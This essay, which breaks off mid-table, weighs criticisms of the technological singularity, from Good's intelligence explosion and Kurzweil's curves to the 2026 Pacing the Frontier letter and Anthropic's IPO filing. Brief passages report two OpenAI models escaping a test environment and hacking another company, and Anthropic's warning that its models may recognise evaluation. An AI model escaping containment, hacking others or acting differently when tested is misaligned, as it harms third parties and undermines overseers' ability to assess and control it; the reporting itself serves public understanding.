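# Is the singularity a mystification and a distraction? The criticisms and the replies

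## What is the singularity, and what do its critics object to?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which machine intelligence drives change faster than people can predict or control. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised it in 2005, and by 2026 several technology executives were declaring that it had begun. Its defenders, whether they welcome or fear a singularity, think one is likely enough to prepare for. Its critics think the idea presents ordinary engineering as destiny, or is too vague or too remote to deserve the attention it gets.

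Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all intellectual tasks. Both definitions measure AI against people, which some researchers find unhelpful. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) instead define intelligence as the power to steer the world towards one's preferences, divided by the resources used. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many defenders think a singularity would carry such a risk, but the two ideas are separate, since a singularity might go well and a nuclear war could end humanity without one.

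### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity has no finite value, such as x = 0 for the function 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. The earliest well-known use of the word for human history is second-hand. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about how technology was advancing faster and faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's one-sentence account mentions no mechanism, date or thinking machines. Von Neumann's own 1955 essay in Fortune, *Can we survive technology*, describes a crisis that arose because industrial progress was running out of geographical and political room, which suggests that he had a more down-to-earth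 problem in mind.

Thinking machines entered the discussion separately. In 1951, Alan Turing expected that such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and eventually take control (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments). Most later writers repeat an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good considered a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a still better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people needed to make.

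Even if a machine can design a better successor, it does not follow that each round of improvement will be as large as the last or come faster. If each step is harder than the one before, progress could slow down and stop. Good called the intelligence explosion unquestionable, but he did not estimate its speed in the passage. He also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

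Gizmodo's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we*... points out that when later writers quote Good, his opening sentence, which makes human survival depend on the early construction of such a machine, almost always goes missing. So does the condition at the end of the famous passage, that the machine would be our last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good therefore expressed both hope and fear, while some later defenders have taken up the hope and others the fear.

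Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, named the idea. By his own account in the SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry, he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He published the idea in the magazine Omni in January 1983, comparing the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was partly describing a problem for novelists. He suggested that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

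Vinge (1993) turned this into an argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He reasoned that progress would speed up once minds greater than ours drove it, and that those minds would create still greater ones on a still shorter timescale. Based on the steady improvement of computer hardware, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he read as a remark about normal progress. Vinge thought that without superhuman intelligence there would be a glut of technical riches but no singularity.

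Ray Kurzweil used the word more loosely. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defined the Singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. *Progress at light speed*, a Christian Science Monitor report on the book from the same year, gives his date as around 2045. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, whereas Good had imagined machines leaving people behind.

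Kurzweil's central claim is that the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024. His figure is correct if each decade runs at the speed it reaches at its end, while a smooth doubling gives roughly 15,000 years. This is exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, and Kurzweil says explicitly that the growth rates stay finite. His Singularity is a stretch of the curve that looks vertical to people living at today's pace, not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

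### Three meanings of one word

By the 2000s, people arguing about "the singularity" often meant different things by it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who himself expected an intelligence explosion, distinguished three schools of thought in a 2007 essay for the blog of MIRI, the research institute he had co-founded. He separated each school's modest core claim from its strong one.

Kurzweil's school of thought is called accelerating change. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong version, progress follows curves so smooth that we can use them to predict when a technology will arrive.

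Vinge's school, which Yudkowsky called the event horizon, is about a limit to prediction. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superior mind will do requires being at least as clever. For example, to predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue, you would have to play as well as it does.

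Good belongs to the intelligence explosion school, as does Yudkowsky by his own account. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim requires each improvement to lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, just as a nuclear chain reaction grows only if each fission sets off more than one other on average. The process then grows rapidly until it meets physical limits. If the average is below one, the process dies out. With an average of 0.9, for example, one initial improvement would yield ten in total, counting itself.

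The core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Suppose someone extends the trend to 2099 to predict how powerful computers will be, but also expects smarter-than-human AI well before then. On the strong view of accelerating change, the forecast is sound. On the strong event-horizon view, nobody can make it, because that would mean outguessing a superhuman mind. On the strong intelligence-explosion view, it is much too low, because machines that think at the speed of transistors would do the research and progress would no longer be limited to the human pace. Kurzweil makes this kind of forecast, predicting that by 2100 the machine part of human thought will outstrip the unaided brain by a factor of trillions of trillions.

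Writers do not always keep to the strong claims of their own school. Vinge wrote that our models "must be discarded" at the singularity, but he evidently thought a few things remained foreseeable. In the same paper, he predicted that superhuman minds will communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows and will be able to copy and merge parts of themselves.

A criticism of one meaning of the singularity can leave the others untouched. Showing that Kurzweil chose his historical milestones to fit a curve weakens the case for accelerating change, but Good's argument used no curve. A weak chess player cannot name Deep Blue's next move but can safely predict that Deep Blue will win, so people can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the steps. That is a good reply to the strong event-horizon claim, but it does not count against an intelligence explosion. Evidence that research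 gets harder as a field matures matters directly to the explosion, because it bears on whether each improvement leads to more than one other. That evidence leaves open whether a single generation of superhuman machines, with no runaway after it, would already make the future as strange as Vinge expected.

### Institutions and newer terms

Organisations also began using the word in their names. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and from 2006 to 2012 an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, brought supporters of the idea together. In 2009 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announced Singularity University, a private institute that runs courses on fast-moving technologies. In December 2012 the university acquired the Summit, and the Singularity Institute agreed to give up its name. The institute became the Machine Intelligence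 Research Institute, or MIRI.

MIRI (2013) said it changed its name to avoid confusion between the two brands. Concern for its standing among scientists partly influenced the choice of the new name. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) reported market research showing that researchers could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow. Onlookers were more openly embarrassed by the old word. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter under *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*... welcomed the change because the word had "pretty much lost its meaning".

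Researchers who expect rapid AI progress now write more often of an "intelligence explosion" or a "takeoff" than of a "singularity". Neither term is new, but both are more exact. "Intelligence explosion" refers to recursive self-improvement, a mechanism in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more. People can study the parts of this mechanism separately. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, for instance, distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software from one that also needs better chip designs, and from one that needs new chip factories too. The distinction matters because building factories takes far longer than improving software.

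"Takeoff" refers to the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and "slow" and "fast" describe how long it lasts. The term separates the speed of the change from its cause. *What are the differences between a singularity*..., an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Yudkowsky argued for a sudden takeoff inside one self-improving system, while the economist Robin Hanson expected a more gradual process spread across many systems. The AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but still predicts a slow takeoff. A fast takeoff without an intelligence explosion is also possible, since human engineers might improve AI in leaps so large that self-improvement hardly has time to matter. These positions are hard to tell apart using only the word "singularity".

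### The five objections

Critics of the singularity make five main complaints.

- Mystification: talk of a singularity presents AI as a force with a destiny of its own, and so hides the choices, labour and interests of the people behind it.
- Abstraction: the idea is so loose that no observation could count for or against it.
- Distance: even if a singularity is possible, it lies too far in the future to deserve attention now.
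- Recognition only in retrospect: people living through a singularity could not tell that they were in one, so the concept is no help to them in deciding what to do.
- Distraction: talk of future AI catastrophe or transformation reduces attention to the harms that AI causes today.

The mystification and distraction objections are independent. The first is about how people talk about the singularity, and it could be fair even if everything Good predicted came true. For example, a company might describe a real intelligence explosion as fate to avoid blame for starting it. The second is about where journalists, funders and governments direct their attention, and the date of the singularity does not settle it. Concern about a singularity fifty years away might attract useful funding that would not otherwise have gone to AI's present harms, while attention to one five years away might still crowd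 out a scandal that needs fixing this year.

Some of the objections conflict with each other. A critic who calls the singularity meaningless cannot also say that it is far off, because saying when it will happen assumes that the term means something. The objection that a singularity could be recognised only in retrospect is hard to reconcile with the objection that the idea is too abstract, since people can recognise an event afterwards only if they have some idea of what they are looking for. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the singularity is far off, because if nobody inside a singularity could tell that it had started, nobody today can be sure that it is still decades away.

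A critic can avoid the first of these clashes by arguing that the singularity is too vague to test in Kurzweil's broad sense, and clear enough but remote in Good's narrow sense. That position is consistent, but the critic must then make two separate cases, one about a definition and one about a forecast, and evidence for either does not help establish the other.

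## Does the idea hide human choices behind a quasi-religious story?

The mystification objection contains three claims. Some critics say that the singularity has the form of a religious prophecy. Others say that people who talk about it describe technology as making itself, so that nobody appears to be in charge of it. The third claim is that the story benefits the companies that sell AI. Each claim depends on different evidence, and a critic could be right about one and wrong about the others.

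### The comparison with religious prophecy

The technology writer Kevin Kelly compared the singularity with the Rapture in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 blog post on The Technium. Some evangelical Christians believe that Jesus will return and lift living believers into heaven, so that they never die. According to Kelly, Kurzweil and others expect much the same from superintelligent machines. They think the machines will copy people's minds or keep repairing their bodies, so that anyone who lives until the singularity, around 2040, need never die. In both stories the event is sudden and due soon, and people get repaired bodies with their minds intact.

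Academics have made the comparison at greater length. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world. He argued that both groups of writers felt out of place in the present world and expected a perfect new one, in which they would have purified bodies. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the philosopher John Gray placed such hopes in a longer history of people who looked to science for the victory over death that religion had promised.

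Gizmodo's *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen* describes a believer who told its author that eating potato chips after the singularity would bring sublime ecstasy. The essay objects that this future resembles Heaven, which has no new problems, whereas every powerful technology creates some. Penicillin cured infections that had killed people for centuries, but bacteria then evolved into nastier forms. Factories greatly increased production, but they also created the polluted Manchester that shocked Friedrich Engels in the mid-nineteenth century.

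This is a good argument against expecting paradise, but the essayist goes too far in claiming that penicillin left people just as vulnerable to disease in the long term. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who is also hostile to the singularity, notes in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent between the 1880s and the 1960s, and he gives much of the credit to inventions of that period, including vaccines and antibiotics. The argument also has little force against defenders who expect a catastrophe, since they already predict new problems.

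Resembling a religious belief does not make a forecast false. People told myths about flying for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. To show that the singularity will not happen, a critic has to find a flaw in the proposed mechanism, which Kelly also tries to do. He points out that immortality does not follow from superintelligence, because a person's self may not be portable and intelligence alone may not solve bodily death quickly.

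Kelly also questions whether people are clever enough to start an intelligence explosion. He imagines three types of mind. A Type 1 mind can conceive of another kind of intelligence but cannot build even a copy of its own. A Type 2 mind can build minds like itself, but none that are much smarter. A Type 3 mind can build one smart enough to build a still smarter one. Good's argument requires people to be Type 3, which Kelly calls an assumption. He notes that a chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant but still cannot make a mind smarter than its own. This example is weaker than it looks, because chimpanzees teach their young little that builds on earlier discoveries, while people have accumulated technical knowledge over thousands of years. No individual human could design a modern computer from scratch either. But Kelly's doubt is at least about the mechanism, so it doesn't depend on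 any comparison with the Rapture.

Defenders often reply that they are warning people, not promising them anything, and that wishful thinking can hardly explain a belief in one's own extinction. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This reply rebuts the charge of wishful thinking but is weaker against the comparison with prophecy, because religious writers have predicted the end of the world as often as the paradise that follows it.

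In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport criticises the people who warn about it. He says that in an interview Yudkowsky explained why superintelligent machines would be deadly, but never how anyone would build them. Newport compares this to lecturing a bioethics conference about fences for a cloned tyrannosaur before anyone has shown how to clone one. He suggests that Yudkowsky's circle spent years treating rogue AI as a hypothetical, then began treating it as inevitable after ChatGPT appeared, because the sudden progress seemed to confirm their warnings and let them see themselves as potential saviours of humanity.

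In a comment on Newport's essay, an AI safety researcher agreed that today's language models will not lead to superintelligence, but he still defended planning for it. He wrote that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a tyrannosaur, and disagreed only about whether it would take five years or fifteen, people should certainly be discussing fences. He is right that planning for a possibility does not require faith that it will happen, but Newport can still fairly criticize anyone who treats the possibility as a certainty.

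Newport also made the factual claim that the best coding models seemed to struggle to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations. That claim was soon out of date. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said Claude now wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company's engineers merged. The figure is Anthropic's own, and writing code is only part of designing a better AI system. But it is evidence about what machines can do, which a comparison with religion cannot provide.

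The comparison with religion gives outsiders a reason to be careful about testimony. If some people would believe in the singularity whatever the evidence, their belief is little evidence of whether it will happen, and a thousand such believers provide no more evidence than one. This would be a serious problem for defenders if only enthusiasts agreed with them, but many working scientists do too, and Nordmann offers an explanation for that.

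### Trust among experts

Nordmann thinks that experts greet extraordinary claims in their own disciplines with scepticism and even indignation. However, cells, chips with billions of transistors and programs with hundreds of thousands of lines of code are too complex for one discipline to study alone. Researchers therefore join projects in which an electronics engineer and a physiologist cannot check each other's statements and have to take them on trust. Each also wants to believe that their own modest results will have wonderful effects in combination with everyone else's, particularly when funding depends on it. In this way, Nordmann writes, "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes".

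One of his examples shows how this could go wrong. In 2002, people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface. By 2006, they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts extended the trend and expected communication as fast as speech by 2020. Engineers can measure the number of bits, but sending them took great concentration. To make it effortless, researchers would have to know much more about how particular thoughts correspond to brain processes, and engineers cannot supply that knowledge. Similarly, a "lab on a chip" can take many more measurements from a drop of blood, but doctors already have more data than they can put to good use. Better diagnosis depends on progress in pathology and physiology, which the chip's designers can only hope for.

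Nordmann's account is plausible, but he doesn't support it with interviews or surveys of people in such projects. A critic also can't use it to show that the experts are wrong, because climate scientists and particle physicists must trust colleagues in other fields too, and they are often right. The account does show that agreement among experts from several disciplines may be weaker evidence than it seems, because few of them have checked the whole argument.

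Nordmann's account fits the situation in 2026 less well than the one he described. The main claim is now that AI systems will soon do most of the work of AI research, and the people who make it are AI researchers. By Nordmann's reasoning, they should be hard to convince of an extraordinary claim about their own discipline. His account applies better to what they say about other fields. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in 2025 that the climate solutions people get back from AI would far outweigh the energy it uses. That depends on power grids, materials and politics, where an AI researcher has to rely on other people's expertise.

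AI researchers must also trust instruments they do not fully understand, which was another of Nordmann's worries. Echo Wang and Aditya Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic told investors its models may be aware when it is evaluating them, and that this significantly limits its ability to assess their safety.

### Technology that seems to make itself

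The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in *The First Church of Robotics*, a 2010 essay in The New York Times, that the idea of AI helps people avoid accountability by pretending that machines have taken over human responsibilities. A bank manager who says that "the algorithm" refused a loan, for example, leaves out the people who chose the algorithm, set its threshold and decided that nobody would review the result.

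Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford (2020) called a related habit "enchanted determinism". They were writing about deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. Its promoters describe it as magical, because nobody can fully explain how it works, but also as highly accurate at predicting things about people. Together, these descriptions make a system's results seem hard to question or ignore, so the people who use it don't have to defend them.

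Müller and Spielkamp make the same complaint about policy. They argue that people first guess that superintelligence has some probability of arriving, then treat its arrival as given. That assumption limits every other decision, when superintelligence should be one of the outcomes governments can promote or avoid. In their view, public debate then turns to how to give a superintelligence human values, and citizens stop discussing which AI systems they want, who should build them and under what constraints.

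This describes a bad argument well, but their evidence that leading figures make it is mixed. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying in 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. That boast leaves open whether anyone should build it. They also cite Yudkowsky as a pessimistic determinist, but the article they cite has "We Need to Shut it All Down" in its title, and nobody would demand a shutdown of something they thought people could not stop.

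Their quotation from the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse is more telling. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that business can go on as usual only if current trends, including the growth of training runs, "effectively grind to a halt". That conditional is reasonable, but training runs grow because executives decide to buy more chips and investors decide to pay for them. Calling this growth a trend is accurate, but it makes it easy to forget that those people could decide otherwise. Writers often move from saying that nobody is likely to stop AI development, which is a forecast about human behaviour, to the much stronger claim that nobody could stop it, without giving any further reason.

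In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the literary scholar James O'Sullivan thinks that powerful people deliberately create the impression of inevitability. When technology executives say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". He says this impression leads investors to put in money because AGI seems near, researchers to join the companies because they expect the future to happen there, and governments to put off regulation so as not to hold back their national champions. Other approaches to AI lose funding and staff.

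O'Sullivan describes a self-fulfilling prophecy, which makes it harder to also call the forecast baseless. If the story brings in the money and talent that AGI would require, it makes AGI more likely. He could answer that money will not help if the engineering is impossible, but his essay is about power, so he would need a separate argument about engineering.

Critics can also add to the mythology. O'Sullivan reports that von Neumann foresaw machines that could improve their own design, but Ulam's one sentence about his conversation with von Neumann does not mention machines. O'Sullivan's prose also has the fault that Lanier and AlgorithmWatch complain of. He writes that "superintelligence discourse" constructs the future and draws attention away from the present, as if a way of talking could act by itself. He is more convincing where he names Altman, Elon Musk or Microsoft and says what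 they did.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies treated the speed of AI development as something people can choose in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They saw a real risk that AI capabilities would then improve faster than anyone could understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

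One version of the letter lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Days before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company (Hadas Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. Altman said in an interview that it might be necessary to pace development to give society time to adapt.

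Gold's headline makes the request sound stronger than it was. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted the ability to do so if it became necessary, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains. They also disagreed among themselves. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

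Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi and fears that AI could cause human extinction, argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the limited request was an advantage because people could sign it without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act. But this breadth also makes it hard to tell from a signature what the signatory would accept later, when slowing down might mean delaying a product.

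The letter is strong evidence against the claim that defenders as a group regard the singularity as destiny. Its signatories expect something close to an intelligence explosion and ask for the means to control its pace. In a comment that would also fit AlgorithmWatch's position, Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google, added that if AI will change the world as much as electricity did, people had better be intentional about how they introduce it.

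A critic can reply that the signatories still treat the outcome as inevitable and only attribute it to competition instead of technology. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the situation to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that no individual actor was willing to stop. This is a coordination problem, in which each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but any company that slows down alone falls behind. It differs from determinism because a treaty or a law could change each company's incentives.

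Even so, competitive pressure makes a good excuse. Amodei signed as someone who feels the pressure, but he also runs one of the companies that create it. His rivals can likewise say that they feel the pressure and that he adds to it. They may all be sincere, but if each company blames the others, none takes responsibility for the race.

### Who benefits from the story

In 2021, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Such a critic believes a company's claims about how powerful its product is, but calls that power terrible instead of wonderful. A warning that AI could take over the world may therefore advertise AI.

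O'Sullivan accuses the companies themselves of using danger in this way. Executives who warn of extinction while building the technology look like reluctant guardians whom the public cannot do without. Investors who think they are funding humanity's last invention may stop asking about ordinary profits. He dismisses Anthropic's emphasis on caution as "elaborate safety theatre".

Some professional observers of the industry have come to a similar view. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, described a possible future stage called "closing the loop", when AI agents could build and train their own successors. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* called such writing "marketing gold". A Miami Herald columnist observed that Anthropic's safety message coincided with its growth, since the company had expanded its most powerful model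 a day after filing to go public. This timing proves little. A company that sincerely believed in rapid AI self-improvement would also publish warnings while growing fast, because the same progress would be behind both.

Anthropic's prospectus is a better test, because the company was trying to sell shares and was legally answerable for what it wrote. If talk of danger helps sell AI, a company raising tens of billions of dollars had strong reason to emphasise it, and at first sight Anthropic did. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing is 335 pages long and refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Wang and Soni counted roughly 80 pages on risk and 48 on the business in an earlier draft of the filing. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had devoted only about 38 pages to risk in a prospectus of similar length.

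However, companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that investors cannot later sue them for staying silent. A long list may reflect legal caution more than a sales strategy. Mowshowitz, who takes existential risk very seriously, thinks Anthropic played it down in the filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he writes that the company mentions the risk only briefly and tries to sound as normal as possible. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic uses talk of existential risk to attract investors.

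Anthropic does have a commercial interest in its predictions about how powerful AI will become, though the danger that comes with that power is a liability. In Mowshowitz's reading, recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. Anyone who buys the shares is therefore paying partly for the forecast that Good made in 1965. In the same filing, the company warns that AI may speed up its research faster than it can develop safety measures to match, as *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports.

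But investors did not need to believe in a singularity to buy the shares. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the price range that Anthropic set in November valued it at up to about $1.02 trillion. Its revenue in the latest quarter was roughly $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, so the top valuation is about fifteen times a year's revenue at that rate. That is high for a company with an operating loss, but such fast growth could explain it. O'Sullivan's complaint that AI companies rely on prophecy instead of a business is harder to make now that Anthropic has this much revenue.

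Müller and Spielkamp offer a subtler version of the argument from interest. They say extinction is a convenient risk for companies to worry about because it never threatens profits. Either AI remains under control and the profits are safe, or it escapes control and nobody is left to care about profits. But this leaves out harms that people survive and can sue over, such as when a model breaks out of a test and hacks another company. According to CBS News, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident.

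The best evidence of whether companies mean what they say about safety is what they do when it conflicts with their other interests. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which developers improve AI models. Wang and Soni note that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days later. In its prospectus, the company told investors that a continuous series of releases was "inherent to remaining at the frontier". It had also disclosed that safety work received about 6 percent of its research computing power during one sample week in July. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

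None of this proves that Amodei is insincere, since he argues that the industry has to slow down together. But it does mean that Anthropic has so far given up little by his making these statements, so they are poor evidence of conviction. An outsider should treat them as a regulator treats a drug company's claim that its new medicine works. The claim may be true, but the regulator asks for a trial because the company has an interest in the answer.

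### Responsibility if the forecast is right

Suppose the forecast is correct and AI research is about to accelerate sharply. Anthropic said in an amended filing that one of its future models might soon cross an internal threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The company added that none of its current models had done so, and that it had sometimes been slow to notice such acceleration.

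The phrase "AI-driven progress" could be literally true and still leave out most of what a citizen needs to know. Anthropic's managers decided to use Claude in the company's research. They have also signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure, as Observer reports from the same filing. Those contracts make it more expensive to slow down later. The company says it does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight, and that it may revise its safety policy to keep people in control. People would decide how strict any revision is.

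We can also name those people. Under Anthropic's proposed share structure, Amodei and his six co-founders would together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust would elect most of the board. If machines are about to change human life beyond recognition, these arrangements matter far more than they would at an ordinary software company. A journalist who reports only that "AI is accelerating" leaves them out, even if the forecast is accurate.

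## Do the historical curves point to a special moment?

Graphs of the past are among the best-known evidence for a singularity. Typically, the line is almost flat for most of history and then turns sharply upwards near the present, which makes the present look like a turning point. Sometimes the turning point comes only from how the graph is drawn. But with one kind of growth, a particular date really is special.

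### The moving knee

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 in 1900 and doubles every ten years, reaching 1,024 in 2000. On an ordinary graph of that century, the line stays near the bottom until about 1970, when the quantity is an eighth of its final size, and then climbs steeply. Kurzweil calls this bend the "knee" of the curve. If we extend the graph to 2050, the quantity reaches 32,768, everything before 2000 looks flat, and the knee moves to about 2020, although the doubling time never changed.

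The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected in 2006 that exponential curves have no knees. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) adds that the apparent knee moves whenever we change the vertical scale. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step upwards multiplies the quantity by the same number, an exponential curve becomes a straight line and the knee disappears. The blog post *Singularity is Near* (2005) quotes the investor Steve Jurvetson, who noticed that if you wait five years and plot the curve again, the knee will have moved forward five years.

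Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that an exponential curve looks the same at every point but argued that its consequences differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three more doublings took the network from 10 million to 80 million and changed the world.

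This is a good answer, but it means something other than the curve determines the special moment. Nobody could have learned from the doublings alone that 10 million computers would matter so much more than 10,000. For AI, Kurzweil's threshold is a computer that can reproduce the functions of a human brain, which he thinks requires 10^16 calculations per second. If that estimate is wrong, or if computing power alone is not enough, even a perfectly reliable curve will give the wrong date.

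Modis also argues that no natural growth stays exponential. He expects it to follow an S-curve, which rises fastest halfway to its ceiling and then slows. Early on, an S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential. When the S-curve has reached 10 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 11 percent higher, but at the halfway point it is twice as high. Modis estimated from American oil production and two other examples that a trend at its supposed knee can grow at most about fourteenfold before it stops.

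However, an S-curve is just as easy to misjudge. Modis wrote that internet use had already reached its ceiling at 72 percent of Americans, and that it should not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union. Use is now above 90 percent in both places. A forecaster who expects a ceiling still has to estimate how high it is, and early data help little with that.

### Growth that reaches infinity

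In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. A simple equation for it is

dx/dt = x^(1+a), with a greater than 0.

The left side is the speed at which x grows. If a were 0, the speed would be proportional to x, so growth would be exponential. When a is above 0, the percentage growth rate also rises as x gets larger, and each doubling takes 2^(−a) times as long as the one before.

With a = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 50 years, the next takes 25, then 12.5, and so on. The total never exceeds 100 years, however many intervals we add. The quantity therefore passes every finite number before year 100, when the formula reaches infinity. A smaller positive a makes the intervals shrink more slowly, but their total is still finite. A hyperbolic curve therefore has a special date that stays the same when we redraw the axes.

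People easily confuse the two kinds of growth. Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to his book, takes Kurzweil to mean that progress will double in fourteen years, then in seven, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. Bess calculates that within three decades a doubling would take only about eight hours, which he rightly calls absurd. Intervals that keep halving describe hyperbolic growth, but Kurzweil's stated rule is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Under that rule, if equal amounts of progress took fourteen years and then seven, the next would take nearly five years and the one after that about three and a half. These intervals also shrink, but their total grows without limit, so they don't lead to a final date.

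In the 2018 Princeton CITP post *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten argued that nobody should expect machine intelligence to become literally infinite. Its doubling time would have to shrink to zero, and he knew of no theoretical reason why it should. He added that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano replied in a comment that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run. Annual population growth, for example, rose from 0.001 percent to 0.01, 0.1 and finally 1 percent. Christiano is right about the past, but past acceleration does not show that growth will become infinite, and he did not claim that growth rates could keep rising forever.

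### The doomsday formula of 1960

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal Science. They collected 24 estimates of the world's population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted this formula to them:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and the population becomes infinite.

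They chose this kind of curve because people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might find better ways to support itself and grow even faster. In most species, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food. The formula is the hyperbolic equation with *a* close to 1, so each doubling should take about half the time left before doomsday.

We can work through the formula by hand. In 1960 there were 66.87 years left. That number raised to the power 0.99 is about 64, and dividing 1.79 × 10^11 by 64 gives 2.8 billion people. In 2020 there were 6.87 years left, and the same steps give 27 billion. The table compares the formula with United Nations population estimates.

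| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
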